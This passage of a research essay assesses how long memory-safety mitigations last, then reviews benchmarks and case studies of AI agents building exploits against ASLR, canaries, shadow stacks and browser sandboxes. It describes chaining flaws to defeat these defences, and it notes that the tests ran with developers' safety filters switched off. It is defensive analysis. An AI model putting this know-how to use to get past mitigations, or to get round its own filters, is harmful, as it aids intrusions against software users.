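Many exploits were still alive when the data ended, so estimating the average lifespan required an assumption about the future. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant hazard and estimated a life expectancy of 6.9 years, with a range of 5.39 to 8.84. With that average, a constant hazard implies a half-life of about 4.8 years. This is close to the 5.07 years they had measured without the assumption, so a half-life was a fair summary, at least for this collection.

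They also measured rediscovery, the share of a stockpile that outsiders find and disclose. The median was 5.76 percent over a year and 0.87 percent over 90 days, and about 40 percent of the collection died over the 14 years. A life expectancy of 6.9 years implies a faster loss of about 13 percent a year. The two yearly rates probably differ because yearly losses varied widely and the larger rediscovery sample included exploits that the survival analysis left out.

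BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit from a known flaw. Seventy-one percent of its exploits took a month or less, and the slowest took 955 days. BUSBY moved from stack flaws towards heap flaws as vendors hardened the stack, but its output of memory corruption exploits and the time each took did not change. Mitigations seem to have redirected BUSBY without slowing it. But these times cover only exploits that BUSBY finished, so the data would not show whether mitigations made more attempts fail.

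RAND's numbers cannot substitute for a mitigation's half-life. Disclosing an exploit usually ends its useful life because the vendor fixes the flaw, whereas publishing a bypass gives more attackers a way past the mitigation. The study does show how long skilled people can keep this kind of secret.

A second study supports the constant-hazard model for flaws. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long 5,914 vulnerabilities had been in 11 open-source projects before developers fixed them. The average was about four years, and project averages ranged from about two years for Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, to about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes fitted the curve that a constant hazard produces. The sample includes only flaws that developers eventually fixed, so it has the survivor problem that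 Cobalt describes.

### Why mitigations fit the model badly

The table dates only public bypasses. If attackers hide bypasses as well as BUSBY hid its exploits, the true first bypass could come years before the recorded one, and the half-life of 1.4 years would be too long. Weaknesses can also go unnoticed. NCC Group lists a Linux protection for the lowest part of memory, shipped in 2007, as ineffective and easy to bypass until 2019, but on paper it would have counted as effective for those twelve years.

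The cases are also not independent, although the 95 percent ranges are valid only if they are. Vreugdenhil's exploit got past DEP and ASLR together, and the Conficker worm defeated DEP and canaries. The processor leaks that Na and colleagues studied could likewise produce several bypasses at once. Ten related bypasses carry less information than ten independent ones, so the real uncertainty is wider than the calculated range.

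Calendar years are a poor measure of how heavily a mitigation has been attacked. Shadow stacks may have faced less serious effort in six years than Google's split caches did in the six weeks they survived with a reward on offer. Hours of skilled work spent on attacks would be a better measure, but nobody records them publicly.

Vendors also change mitigations after release, so even the starting date can be hard to determine. Control Flow Guard first appeared in a preview of Windows 8.1, but Microsoft disabled it in the finished version for compatibility reasons, according to Zhang's *Bypass Control Flow Guard Comprehensively*. In a 2016 Black Hat talk, *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, Microsoft engineers dated its return to an optional update on 7 November 2014 and a default one on 11 February 2015. The first bypass appeared by 25 March, the date in Vumetric's *Exploiting CVE-2015-0311,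 Part II* (2015). The guard therefore lasted four and a half months from the optional update, or six weeks from the default one.

A bypass isn't always permanent, either. Microsoft's *When ASLR makes the difference* (2014) describes three updates that closed known routes around ASLR. Two later exploits, one for Flash and one for Internet Explorer 8, relied on an unrandomized Office library that Microsoft had already fixed, and would have failed on up-to-date machines running Vista or later. The same article describes an old version of Java as a "very common" way past ASLR in real attacks, because it loaded an unrandomized library into the browser. Updates were thus restoring ASLR in some places while attackers routinely bypassed it in others. Simple survival analysis treats a bypass as a permanent failure, but these look more like failures that can be repaired and then recur. Statistical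 methods for repeated events exist, but they would need dates for every repair and every new bypass.

The assumption of a constant hazard also fits mitigations less well than flaws. At 0.5 bypasses a year, about a third of the 11 mitigations should have been bypassed within ten months, but six were. The Kaplan–Meier median is therefore ten months, compared with the 1.4 years implied by a constant hazard at that rate. One explanation is that the group mixes weak designs with strong ones. The weak ones fail quickly, so the survivors seem to grow safer with age although none of them has improved. For routine bypass, the hazard may instead rise as a protected system becomes common enough to be worth attacking.

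The hazard could also change from one period to the next, as it would if AI made every kind of search easier. The three oldest defences in the calculation had three bypasses in a combined nine years, a half-life of about two years. The eight later ones had seven in a combined 10.7 years, a half-life of about one year. This is weak evidence of acceleration, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four, and three of the later bypasses came from Google's contests. Only the most recent of the ten bypasses, on the Mac, is known to have involved an AI model.

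### Prices, bounties and other measures

Exploit prices could show how much a mitigation costs attackers after the first bypass, which dates cannot. If the price of a browser exploit doubles when a mitigation ships and stays high, the mitigation is still working even though attackers can bypass it. If the price falls back, the mitigation is becoming less effective.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that labour cost about $30,000 per exploit. They assumed 30 days to find a flaw, 22 days to exploit it, and a developer paid $150,000 a year plus 40 percent in overheads. Government buyers were paying mostly between $50,000 and $100,000 in 2016, and sometimes up to $300,000, so labour explained only part of the price. Scarcity and demand explained much of the rest. A mitigation might raise the price, but so might a popular new phone or a single buyer with an urgent need. Reported prices are also unreliable.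 One firm said it charged three to five times the figures on a well-known public price list, and other people in the trade said sellers commonly exaggerate to influence the market.

Comparing an exploit's price with the price of the vulnerability alone would remove some of this noise, because both depend on the same product's popularity, while mitigations mainly affect the gap between them. In its 2016 talk, Microsoft put the market value of exploits at ten times that of vulnerabilities. It also announced a bounty for the Edge browser that paid up to $15,000 for a flaw with a working exploit and up to $6,000 for a well-reported flaw without one, a ratio of only 2.5. A company sets bounties to suit its own needs, so they are a weak guide to what attackers would pay. Ten years of such ratios for one product would be far more useful than either figure alone.

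Bounties are also useful when nobody claims them. If a large reward for a bypass goes unclaimed for two years, that is much better evidence of a mitigation's strength than two years in which nobody was trying to break it. This holds only while the reward is worth the effort and the rules cover the bypasses that attackers would use. Microsoft's rules for Control Flow Guard covered only some of them.

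Vendors can also measure results directly. According to Microsoft's talk, attackers exploited, within 30 days of the patch, 61 of the 218 serious flaws that the company patched in 2010 (28 percent) and 18 of the 414 it patched in 2015 (4 percent). Part of the drop in the percentage comes from the larger number of flaws reported, but the number exploited also fell. These counts leave out attacks that Microsoft never saw. Microsoft's internal attack team also timed how long it needed to break into the company's systems, and designed mitigations to lengthen that time. Repeating such a test every year with the same budget would measure a mitigation's decline without waiting for an attacker to reveal it.

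## How well do AI agents get past mitigations in controlled tests?

Nobody publishes a yearly test of mitigations with a fixed attacking budget, but some tests of AI agents come close. Researchers give an agent real flaws and count how many it can exploit with defences on and off. In the most direct of these tests, published in May 2026, the strongest agent exploited 157 flaws with standard defences off and 45 of the same flaws with them on. Four of the seven models tested could not repeat any of their successes with the defences on.

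### One flaw behind many defences

A smaller experiment that January covered more kinds of defence. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had used an AI agent to find a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan reports how agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then tried to exploit the flaw in six scenarios. The scenarios differed in the defences, the goal and what the agent could assume. In some, for example, the agent did not know the heap's starting state.

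Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Together the agents built more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour to solve, and 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a given file. Heelan turned on ASLR, non-executable memory, a hardware shadow stack, and fine-grained CFI on the QuickJS program, and made the program's table of library addresses read-only. Heelan also removed QuickJS's own functions for accessing files and the operating system, and a sandbox stopped the program from launching other programs. GPT-5.2 did this in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. The run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running alongside it.

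The shadow stack stopped the usual way of reusing code, which depends on corrupting return addresses, but GPT-5.2 found a route that did not corrupt them. The result cannot be used as a first-bypass date for shadow stacks, because Heelan assembled the target for the experiment rather than testing a shipping product.

Heelan cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. Heelan expects agents to manage the larger engines now or soon, but thinks nobody can be sure until somebody spends the tokens to test this. Heelan also notes that the agents used known flaws in the defences and known gaps in how people deploy them, and did not break any defence in a new, general way. Heelan could not find GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario written down anywhere, but suspected that professional exploit developers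 already knew it.

The second caveat is little reassurance about older mitigations. Human exploit developers also rely mostly on known gaps, as Heelan points out, and ASLR has more than two decades of published weaknesses that an agent can use. A defence released last year has far fewer, so an agent that only reuses known ideas should find it harder to bypass.

### The same flaws with the defences off and on

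Heelan's experiment shows that an agent can get past several defences at once, but not how much they hindered it. ExploitGym tests this by comparing results on the same flaws with and without defences. Of its 898 flaws, all since fixed, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and 193 from the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues gave agents the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but withheld the fix. To succeed, an agent had to read a secret that it could reach only by running unauthorised code. A second agent checked that the exploit had used the flaw provided.

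ASLR and stack canaries protected ordinary programs. V8 had ASLR and its heap sandbox, which separates the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects from the rest of the process. The kernel had KASLR and a restriction that keeps ordinary users away from some of its more exposed parts.

The team first ran every task with these defences off and a two-hour limit. It then turned the defences on and re-ran the tasks each agent had solved. The survival fraction is the share of an agent's original exploits that it could rebuild with the defences on.

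| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All | Survival fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 | 45 of 157 | 29 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 | 21 of 120 | 18 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 | 6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 15 | 0 percent |

The other three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, rebuilt none of their 23 exploits. Opus 4.6's zero out of 15 is weak evidence on its own, since a model with a true survival fraction of 18 percent would score zero about one time in 18. The combined result for all four models, zero out of 38, is much stronger evidence, because at 18 percent it would happen less than once in a thousand times.

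Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exploited 57 of the 61 flaws that the other models exploited between them, so the models with low scores were not working on harder flaws. Getting past the defences therefore seems to take skill beyond what the basic exploit needs, and only the newest models had much of it. Persistence may be part of that skill. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and the team found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit.

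The results do not show which kind of software has the best defences. Across all models, 15 percent of exploits survived in ordinary programs, 23 percent in V8 and 33 percent in the kernel, but the kernel figure rests on only 36 exploits. The two strongest models also had opposite results in V8, where Mythos Preview had its highest survival rate, 45 percent, and GPT-5.5 had its lowest, 11 percent. The published counts cover each domain's defences switched on together, so they cannot separate the effect of ASLR from that of canaries or the heap sandbox.

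In one attempt with the defences off, GPT-5.4 started from five lines of JavaScript that crashed only a debugging build of V8 and turned them into full code execution on the ordinary build. With the defences on, it failed because ASLR kept it from getting reliable addresses and the sandboxes blocked later steps. When agents did get past the defences, they often used already published weaknesses, as in Heelan's experiment.

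With the defences off, GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. That comes to roughly $260 per working exploit, including the cost of failed attempts. GPT-5.4 cost less per task but more per working exploit, at about $420. Wang and colleagues did not publish costs for the runs with defences on, so the published results don't show how much a mitigation adds to the cost of an exploit.

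### What the survival fraction gets wrong

Two choices in the re-run make mitigations look stronger than they are. The team re-ran only the tasks that an agent had already solved, and gave it one attempt at each. An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time under the same conditions, so some of the failures attributed to mitigations are due to chance. If Mythos Preview could repeat its successes only 80 percent of the time, it would have rebuilt about 126 of its 157 exploits with the defences still off, and the 45 it rebuilt with them on would be 36 percent of that number. The re-run also skipped flaws that the agent had missed the first time, some of which it might have exploited on another try even with the defences on.

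The time limit also affects how many exploits an agent finds, at least for the strongest model. With six hours per task and the defences off, Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits within half an hour, but Mythos Preview kept finding more well past two hours. Nobody has reported whether extra time helps as much when the defences are on.

ExploitGym also makes mitigations look weaker by letting an agent reset a crashed target and retry until its time runs out. Some agents got past ASLR partly by repeated guessing. On a victim's machine, each guess can crash the program, and somebody may notice. The test therefore leaves out much of the protection that ASLR and canaries provide.

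The judging adds a smaller error. Agents often captured the secret through a flaw other than the one provided, and those runs do not count. Mythos Preview captured the secret on 226 tasks, 69 more than its official score, and GPT-5.5 on 210, which is 90 more. Only a judge built on Claude scored the Mythos Preview runs. When human experts checked a sample of 58 exploits, they found that the judge had wrongly accepted two of the 28 that used another flaw. Anthropic also helped run the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview had extra instructions that the other models lacked. The scores of 29 and 18 percent are therefore stronger evidence that both models can complete some of these tasks than that one model is better than the other.

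It is also unclear how many flaws are left to exploit, because some cannot lead to code execution. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports the benchmark developers' estimate that 60 to 70 percent of the flaws are exploitable with the defences off. At the midpoint of that range, Mythos Preview exploited about 27 percent of the exploitable flaws. Fewer flaws must be exploitable with the defences on, since a mitigation can make some impossible to exploit. Nobody knows how many remain exploitable, so we can't tell how close 45 comes to the maximum.

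### Firefox without its sandbox

Anthropic reported a much larger jump on a different test in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the flaws it had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor 29 more times. Mozilla had fixed all the flaws in Firefox 148.

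The jump is strong evidence about exploit building but weak evidence about mitigations, because the test left out many of them. The target imitated the Firefox process that handles web pages, but without the browser's sandbox, which isolates that process from the rest of the computer, or its other additional defences. Against the real browser, an attacker with one of these exploits would still have to escape the sandbox, which usually requires another flaw.

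Anthropic has since turned the experiment into a standard test with 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the results for three newer models. Opus 5 built full exploits in 131 attempts, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Part of the task is to sort through the crashes and pick a promising one, so the 245 successes involve fewer than 245 different flaws, possibly far fewer. Mythos 5.1's 98 percent success rate also leaves the test almost no room to show further progress.

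Opus 5 is perhaps the most informative of the three because it succeeded in more than half of its attempts, even though Anthropic described it as a general-purpose model that had not been specifically trained for cyber tasks. Anthropic had said much the same of Mythos Preview, attributing its skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, models will keep getting better at building exploits as long as their general ability improves, whether or not developers intend it.

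### Did the survival fraction keep rising?

Nobody appears to have published a survival fraction for any model newer than those in the May 2026 study. Anthropic's September results include ExploitGym, run on a slightly smaller set of 869 flaws, where Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5. However, those results compare two-hour and six-hour time limits, not runs with the defences on and off.

ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, is a partial substitute because its defences are always on. It uses 41 flaws in V8, and according to Epoch AI it targets V8's default release builds, with the heap sandbox, ASLR and canaries enabled. It divides exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice, and a program checks each one. The program also replays exploits against several random memory layouts, so an agent cannot pass by reusing an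 address it found earlier. This makes ExploitBench stricter about reliability than ExploitGym.

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice by exploiting 21 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. No other model did so with the benchmark's standard set-up. The only other model to succeed on the public scoreboard exploited two flaws, using its developer's own tools. In September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 222 of 410 runs.

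Those two results use different units, but they can still be compared. Mythos Preview had six runs at each flaw, so even if every run had succeeded on the 21 flaws it exploited, its success rate would have been 51 percent (126 of 246 runs). Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 54 percent of its runs. It had ten runs at each flaw, so its 222 successes must cover at least 23 flaws. The newer model was therefore better at exploiting V8 with the defences on. The figures don't show by how much, but the gap in success rate is probably more than 3 percentage points, since Mythos Preview is unlikely to have succeeded in every run on those 21 flaws.

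For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Attackers value reliability highly because they may get only one attempt at a real target. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public account of the technique, which qualifies Heelan's second caveat. However, the model had found a better way to exploit one flaw, not a general way past V8's sandbox, and in September Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen novel offensive capability in Mythos 5.1.

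Anthropic's internal tests on open-source software suggest that AI models are now improving more at building exploits than at finding flaws. In one test, a model must find its own flaw in up-to-date software, starting from about 830 entry points in 228 projects, and take the attack as far as it can. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all caused at least a memory error in about 80 percent of trials. They took full control of the program's execution in 4, 13 and 17 cases respectively, so as of September 2026 even the strongest model did so on only about 2 percent of the targets.

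Broader measures also show fast progress, although they do not measure performance against mitigations separately. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on tasks such as taking over a simulated network from start to finish. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and it then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster rate. The institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

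More recently, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model Anthropic released in November was even better at finding vulnerabilities. Given most of this evidence, the survival fraction has probably risen since May. But a model that builds better exploits also succeeds more often with the defences off, so the fraction could stay flat while the number of exploits that get past mitigations, which matters more to defenders, grows.

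### From a test to a real product

None of these tests attacks a complete product. The V8 tests run the engine on its own, so a full success is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab, with the browser's outer sandbox still protecting the computer. ExploitGym has no targets on Windows, iOS or Android, and its switches leave out heap hardening, CFI, shadow stacks and memory tagging, which modern systems use. Heelan's experiment included CFI and a shadow stack, but only on one small program. The survival fraction therefore mostly describes two defences that are more than 20 years old, plus the V8 heap sandbox, which Chrome's developers turned on by default only in 2024.

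The agents also start with a flaw and often an input that triggers it, whereas an attacker has to find both. Because the benchmarks use flaws that have already been fixed, a model may have read about some of them in training. Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs when Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic asked it to exploit certain Linux kernel flaws. ExploitGym's judge is supposed to reject copies of public exploits, and the benchmark blocks most internet access, but neither measure can remove what a model remembers from training. Heelan's test on a previously unknown flaw avoided this problem, as did Anthropic's tests on up-to-date software.

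Wang and colleagues ran their tests under special programmes that switch off the developers' safety filters. When they switched OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5 and used their ordinary instructions, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88 percent of them before the agent had used a single tool. The test results therefore show more than most users could get the models to do. However, filters protect defenders only while every equally capable model has them, and Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models as strong as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to 12 months.

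Some limits of the tests therefore overstate the danger to real products and others understate it, and the net effect is unknown. The tests are much better for comparing models than for predicting how long a mitigation will last. Their clearest result is that, in spring 2026, switching on ASLR, canaries and a heap sandbox still stopped most automatically built exploits, even those from the strongest model.

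Heelan also separates the parts of an attack that an agent can rehearse from those it can't. An agent can easily rehearse building an exploit because it can fail any number of times on its own copy of the software, and a program can check the result. When it breaks into a particular network, one wrong move may alert the victim and end the attempt. Tests with unlimited resets measure the first kind of work. They are much weaker evidence about mitigations that make each attempt on the victim's machine risky, such as memory tagging, although Mythos Preview has already helped experts get past Apple's version on a Mac.

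Heelan would like AI companies and government institutes to publish how many billions of tokens they used to attack the current Linux kernel or Firefox, and how many exploits they got. A result of zero would also be useful if they had used a very large number of tokens. Neither the survival fraction nor the Firefox test provides these figures.

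## What has happened to hardened products since AI joined the search?

Since spring 2026, AI developers, software makers and independent researchers have used AI agents against complete operating systems and browsers, which the benchmarks leave out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly took full control of Linux from an ordinary user's account but could not break in over a network. Researchers working with AI have broken into Chrome, though they needed several flaws each time. Criminals and spies use AI too, but no public case appears to show them defeating an exploit mitigation with it.

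### Linux from outside and from inside

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic described about a month of tests in which Mythos Preview searched real software for unknown flaws. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel's code, the model had found flaws that let an attacker write outside the permitted memory. An attacker could trigger many of them over a network, but the model could not turn any of those into a working exploit, which the team attributed to the kernel's layered defences.

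They did not say which layers mattered. An outside attacker also sees fewer leaks, which was Cook's case for KASLR, but we cannot separate KASLR's effect from that of the other defences using this result. It is close to what Heelan wanted AI companies to publish, a count of zero after a large search. But the number of scans measures the effort spent finding flaws, and the effort spent exploiting them is unclear. Anthropic has since released models that build exploits more reliably, so the result may not hold for them.

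The defences did much worse against an attacker who already had an account on the machine. Anthropic counted nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to gain full control. One flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it, so the model could use one flaw to get past KASLR and another to change the kernel's data. KASLR then meant that the exploit needed one more flaw, but did not prevent it.

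The team also tested the model on flaws that Linux developers had already fixed, which still endanger machines without the fixes. They gave it a list of 100 memory corruption flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for each, tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. At least 21 of the 40 attempts succeeded without human help, some by combining the flaw with others.

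Anthropic reported that one of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. The median exploit in the 2017 RAND study took 22 days to build, or about $12,700 in labour based on the study's salary figures. The RAND sum covers a developer's time, while Anthropic's covers running the model and leaves out the several days that staff spent checking and writing up two of the exploits.

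Both exploits that Anthropic described in detail needed a network-administration permission, which most hardened machines do not give to ordinary users. On those machines, a configuration setting would have stopped both exploits, however capable the model was. Anthropic said it was also reporting exploits of similar complexity that needed no special permission and used unpatched flaws.

### A gap in FreeBSD

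The FreeBSD result looks worse for defenders than anything on Linux. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the kernel's file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that lets anyone who can reach the server take full control of it without logging in. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request. An outside research company had shown that the older Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

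The usual mitigations did not cover the affected code, so the exploit did not have to bypass them. Canaries are meant to catch stack overflows like this one, but FreeBSD built its kernel with a compiler setting that adds them only to functions that hold arrays of characters, and the flawed function stored its data as integers. FreeBSD also loaded its kernel at a fixed address, so the model did not need a leaked address to find code to reuse. The case therefore does not show when any mitigation's lifespan ended. It resembles the compiler fault in NCC Group's list.

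Carlini and colleagues wrote that they might have assumed from reading the code that canaries made the flaw harmless. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed the gap. AI agents could find many more such gaps because they can check thousands of functions that people assume are safe. Defenders can run the same search on their own code, and fixing a gap may take only a change to a compiler setting.

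Other targets held up better, though it is unclear how much their mitigations helped. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a memory corruption flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates a cloud provider's customers from one another, but could not build a working exploit for it.

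### What Firefox's earlier hardening stopped

Anthropic's Firefox exploits attacked a copy of the page-handling process without its sandbox, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, searched the whole browser for flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

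Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It does not usually build exploits to check such ratings, so the count is weak evidence of how many of the flaws could get past Firefox's defences. Mozilla also says that one flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser.

Mozilla also reported a rarer case in which a defence visibly stopped an AI agent. In earlier years, several researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes in the browser's main process. Prototypes are shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit behaviour. Instead of fixing each report separately, Mozilla changed the design to freeze these prototypes by default. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI search, they saw many attempts to use the old route, all blocked by the frozen prototypes. Mozilla gave no count and was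 judging its own design, but the logs are still better evidence than a lack of reported attacks, because they show that an agent tried and failed.

Other parts of the sandbox did less well. The AI search found several ways out of it and a gap in RLBox, a system that confines outside code libraries within a process. For the sandbox tests, Mozilla let the model modify the sandboxed process to simulate an attacker who had already taken it over. A real attacker would need a separate exploit to take over the process.

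### Chrome with AI and without it

Calif, the firm behind the Mac exploit that got past Apple's memory tagging, also attacked Chrome in 2026. Its *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes an exploit that starts in V8 and ends in the process that handles graphics. That process has more privileges than the one that handles web pages, but Chrome still restricts it. Three people working part-time finished the exploit in about three months, using Gemini, Claude and Codex. It was reliable by the first week of June, and Google paid them $117,000 in rewards.

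The exploit needed five flaws, three of them mainly to get past mitigations. Two of those three were leaks, one in each process, and the third broke out of V8's heap sandbox. Without those defences, the team might have needed only two flaws.

Calif found AI most useful for repetitive work. Claude and Codex arranged the heap and tuned the exploit with little guidance until it succeeded almost every time, a job the researchers said they could have done themselves with enough patience. Claude also suggested a mathematical result that helped the team bypass ASLR in the graphics process. The researchers chose what to show the models and checked their answers. When Claude tried to move the exploit from a test program to the real browser on its own, it failed until someone gave it a short hint.

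Calif guesses that a leading security firm would once have needed six months to a year of nearly full-time work to get the same result. The researcher who found the flaws had almost no previous experience with browsers, which suggests that AI is letting more people attempt such work.

In October, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that XBOW, a security company, had built a Chrome exploit in six days with AI help, the same time Calif needed for its Mac exploit. The exploit ran code on Windows and had a headline value of $250,000. XBOW still had to combine three flaws to get through Chrome's layers, all of which Google has fixed. Calif had earlier spent three months on Chrome, but the difference overstates any gain from newer models, because Calif's team worked part-time and the two groups used different flaws.

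The account by Esage (2026), an independent security researcher, is a useful comparison because it credits no AI tools. Esage spent several weeks full-time finding and exploiting Chrome flaws, then published a list of the mitigations in Chrome 148 and whether each had a known bypass. Mitigations blocked some of Esage's own flaws but not others.

MiraclePtr stopped one of them. It protects against use-after-free flaws by blocking the reuse of freed memory while a protected pointer still points to it. Esage looked for a way around it and found none in the time available. But MiraclePtr covers only the pointers that Chrome's developers have wrapped in it, and other flaws Esage found were outside its coverage.

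The second defence to block a flaw was accidental. Chrome's allocator gives each thread (a strand of work that runs alongside others) its own stock of recently freed memory. Developers built this thread cache for speed, but it also meant that only the thread that freed the memory could easily claim it again. In Esage's case, that thread did nothing useful to an attacker before the program used the memory again.

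The V8 heap sandbox did not stop Esage, who exploited a kind of V8 flaw that the sandbox does not fully cover. According to Esage, every publicly known bypass has come from bugs in the sandbox's own code. Researchers reported more than 80 such issues in 2025, and Chrome's developers have been removing the patterns behind them.

Esage lists older defences, including ASLR, canaries, non-executable memory and CFI, as bypassed, and calls most of them "cost-raisers". But Esage argues that finding a leak to get past ASLR is harder than commonly assumed, because pure leaks are rare in Chrome and a leak is useful only in the same process as the main flaw. Before 2024, a single V8 flaw could often both reveal addresses and take control. The V8 sandbox ended this, which made ASLR harder to defeat years after it was first bypassed. A mitigation can therefore regain some of its value when another one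 closes an easy way around it.

The list also marks Intel's shadow stack as bypassed but gives no case or date. The entry may refer to exploits that avoid return addresses, as GPT-5.2's did in Heelan's experiment.

| Product and starting point | Date | Defences that failed or were missing | Defences that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, over a network | April 2026 | None reported | The kernel's defences together |
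| Linux, from an ordinary account | April 2026 | KASLR, with the help of extra flaws | None in the successful cases |
| FreeBSD, over a network | April 2026 | Canary and kernel randomization missing | None |
| Firefox | April 2026 | Parts of the sandbox, including RLBox | Frozen templates |
| Chrome, Calif with AI | June 2026 | ASLR and the V8 sandbox | Graphics process's restrictions, not attacked |
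| Chrome, Esage | June 2026 | V8 sandbox | MiraclePtr and the thread cache |

The last column is probably too short, because researchers win rewards and attention for exploits that work and rarely write about the flaws they had to abandon. Anthropic, Mozilla and Esage did write about theirs, and all three credited specific defences, or the combination of them, with stopping the exploits. Without more such reports, a list of successful exploits will make mitigations look weaker than they are.

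### Attackers were already ahead of the patch

Researchers can choose a hardened target for its difficulty, but attackers usually look for whatever works. One measure of attackers' speed is time-to-exploit, the gap between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) puts the average at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the fix. Czarniak works at Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, and took the figure from the firm's *M-Trends 2026* report.

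The average can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the fix, because a few long-running secret attacks can lower it a lot. If attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its fix and two others four and five days after theirs, the average would also be minus seven days.

Time-to-exploit also does not measure the strength of mitigations, because it covers flaws of every kind, many of which have nothing to do with memory corruption. *M-Trends 2026* draws on the previous year's intrusions, so the models of spring 2026 cannot have caused its figure. The figure still strengthens the case for mitigations, because they can work before a patch exists.

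More recent reports describe a faster pace. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

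### Have attackers used AI to defeat a mitigation?

The first known AI-built zero-day exploit used by criminals bypassed two-factor authentication rather than a memory mitigation. In May 2026 Google said it had found criminals planning a mass attack with the exploit, which an AI system had probably helped to develop, according to The Hacker News (2026). The target was a web-based administration tool. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes a logic flaw, in which the program trusted something it should have checked. ASLR, canaries and memory tagging do nothing against such a flaw, because the program's memory stays intact.

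Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software originally designed for authorized security testing, which cost little to run and made them faster and more persistent. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It said an agent can take only minutes to find weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface. Attackers who can get in that way don't need to defeat a mitigation.

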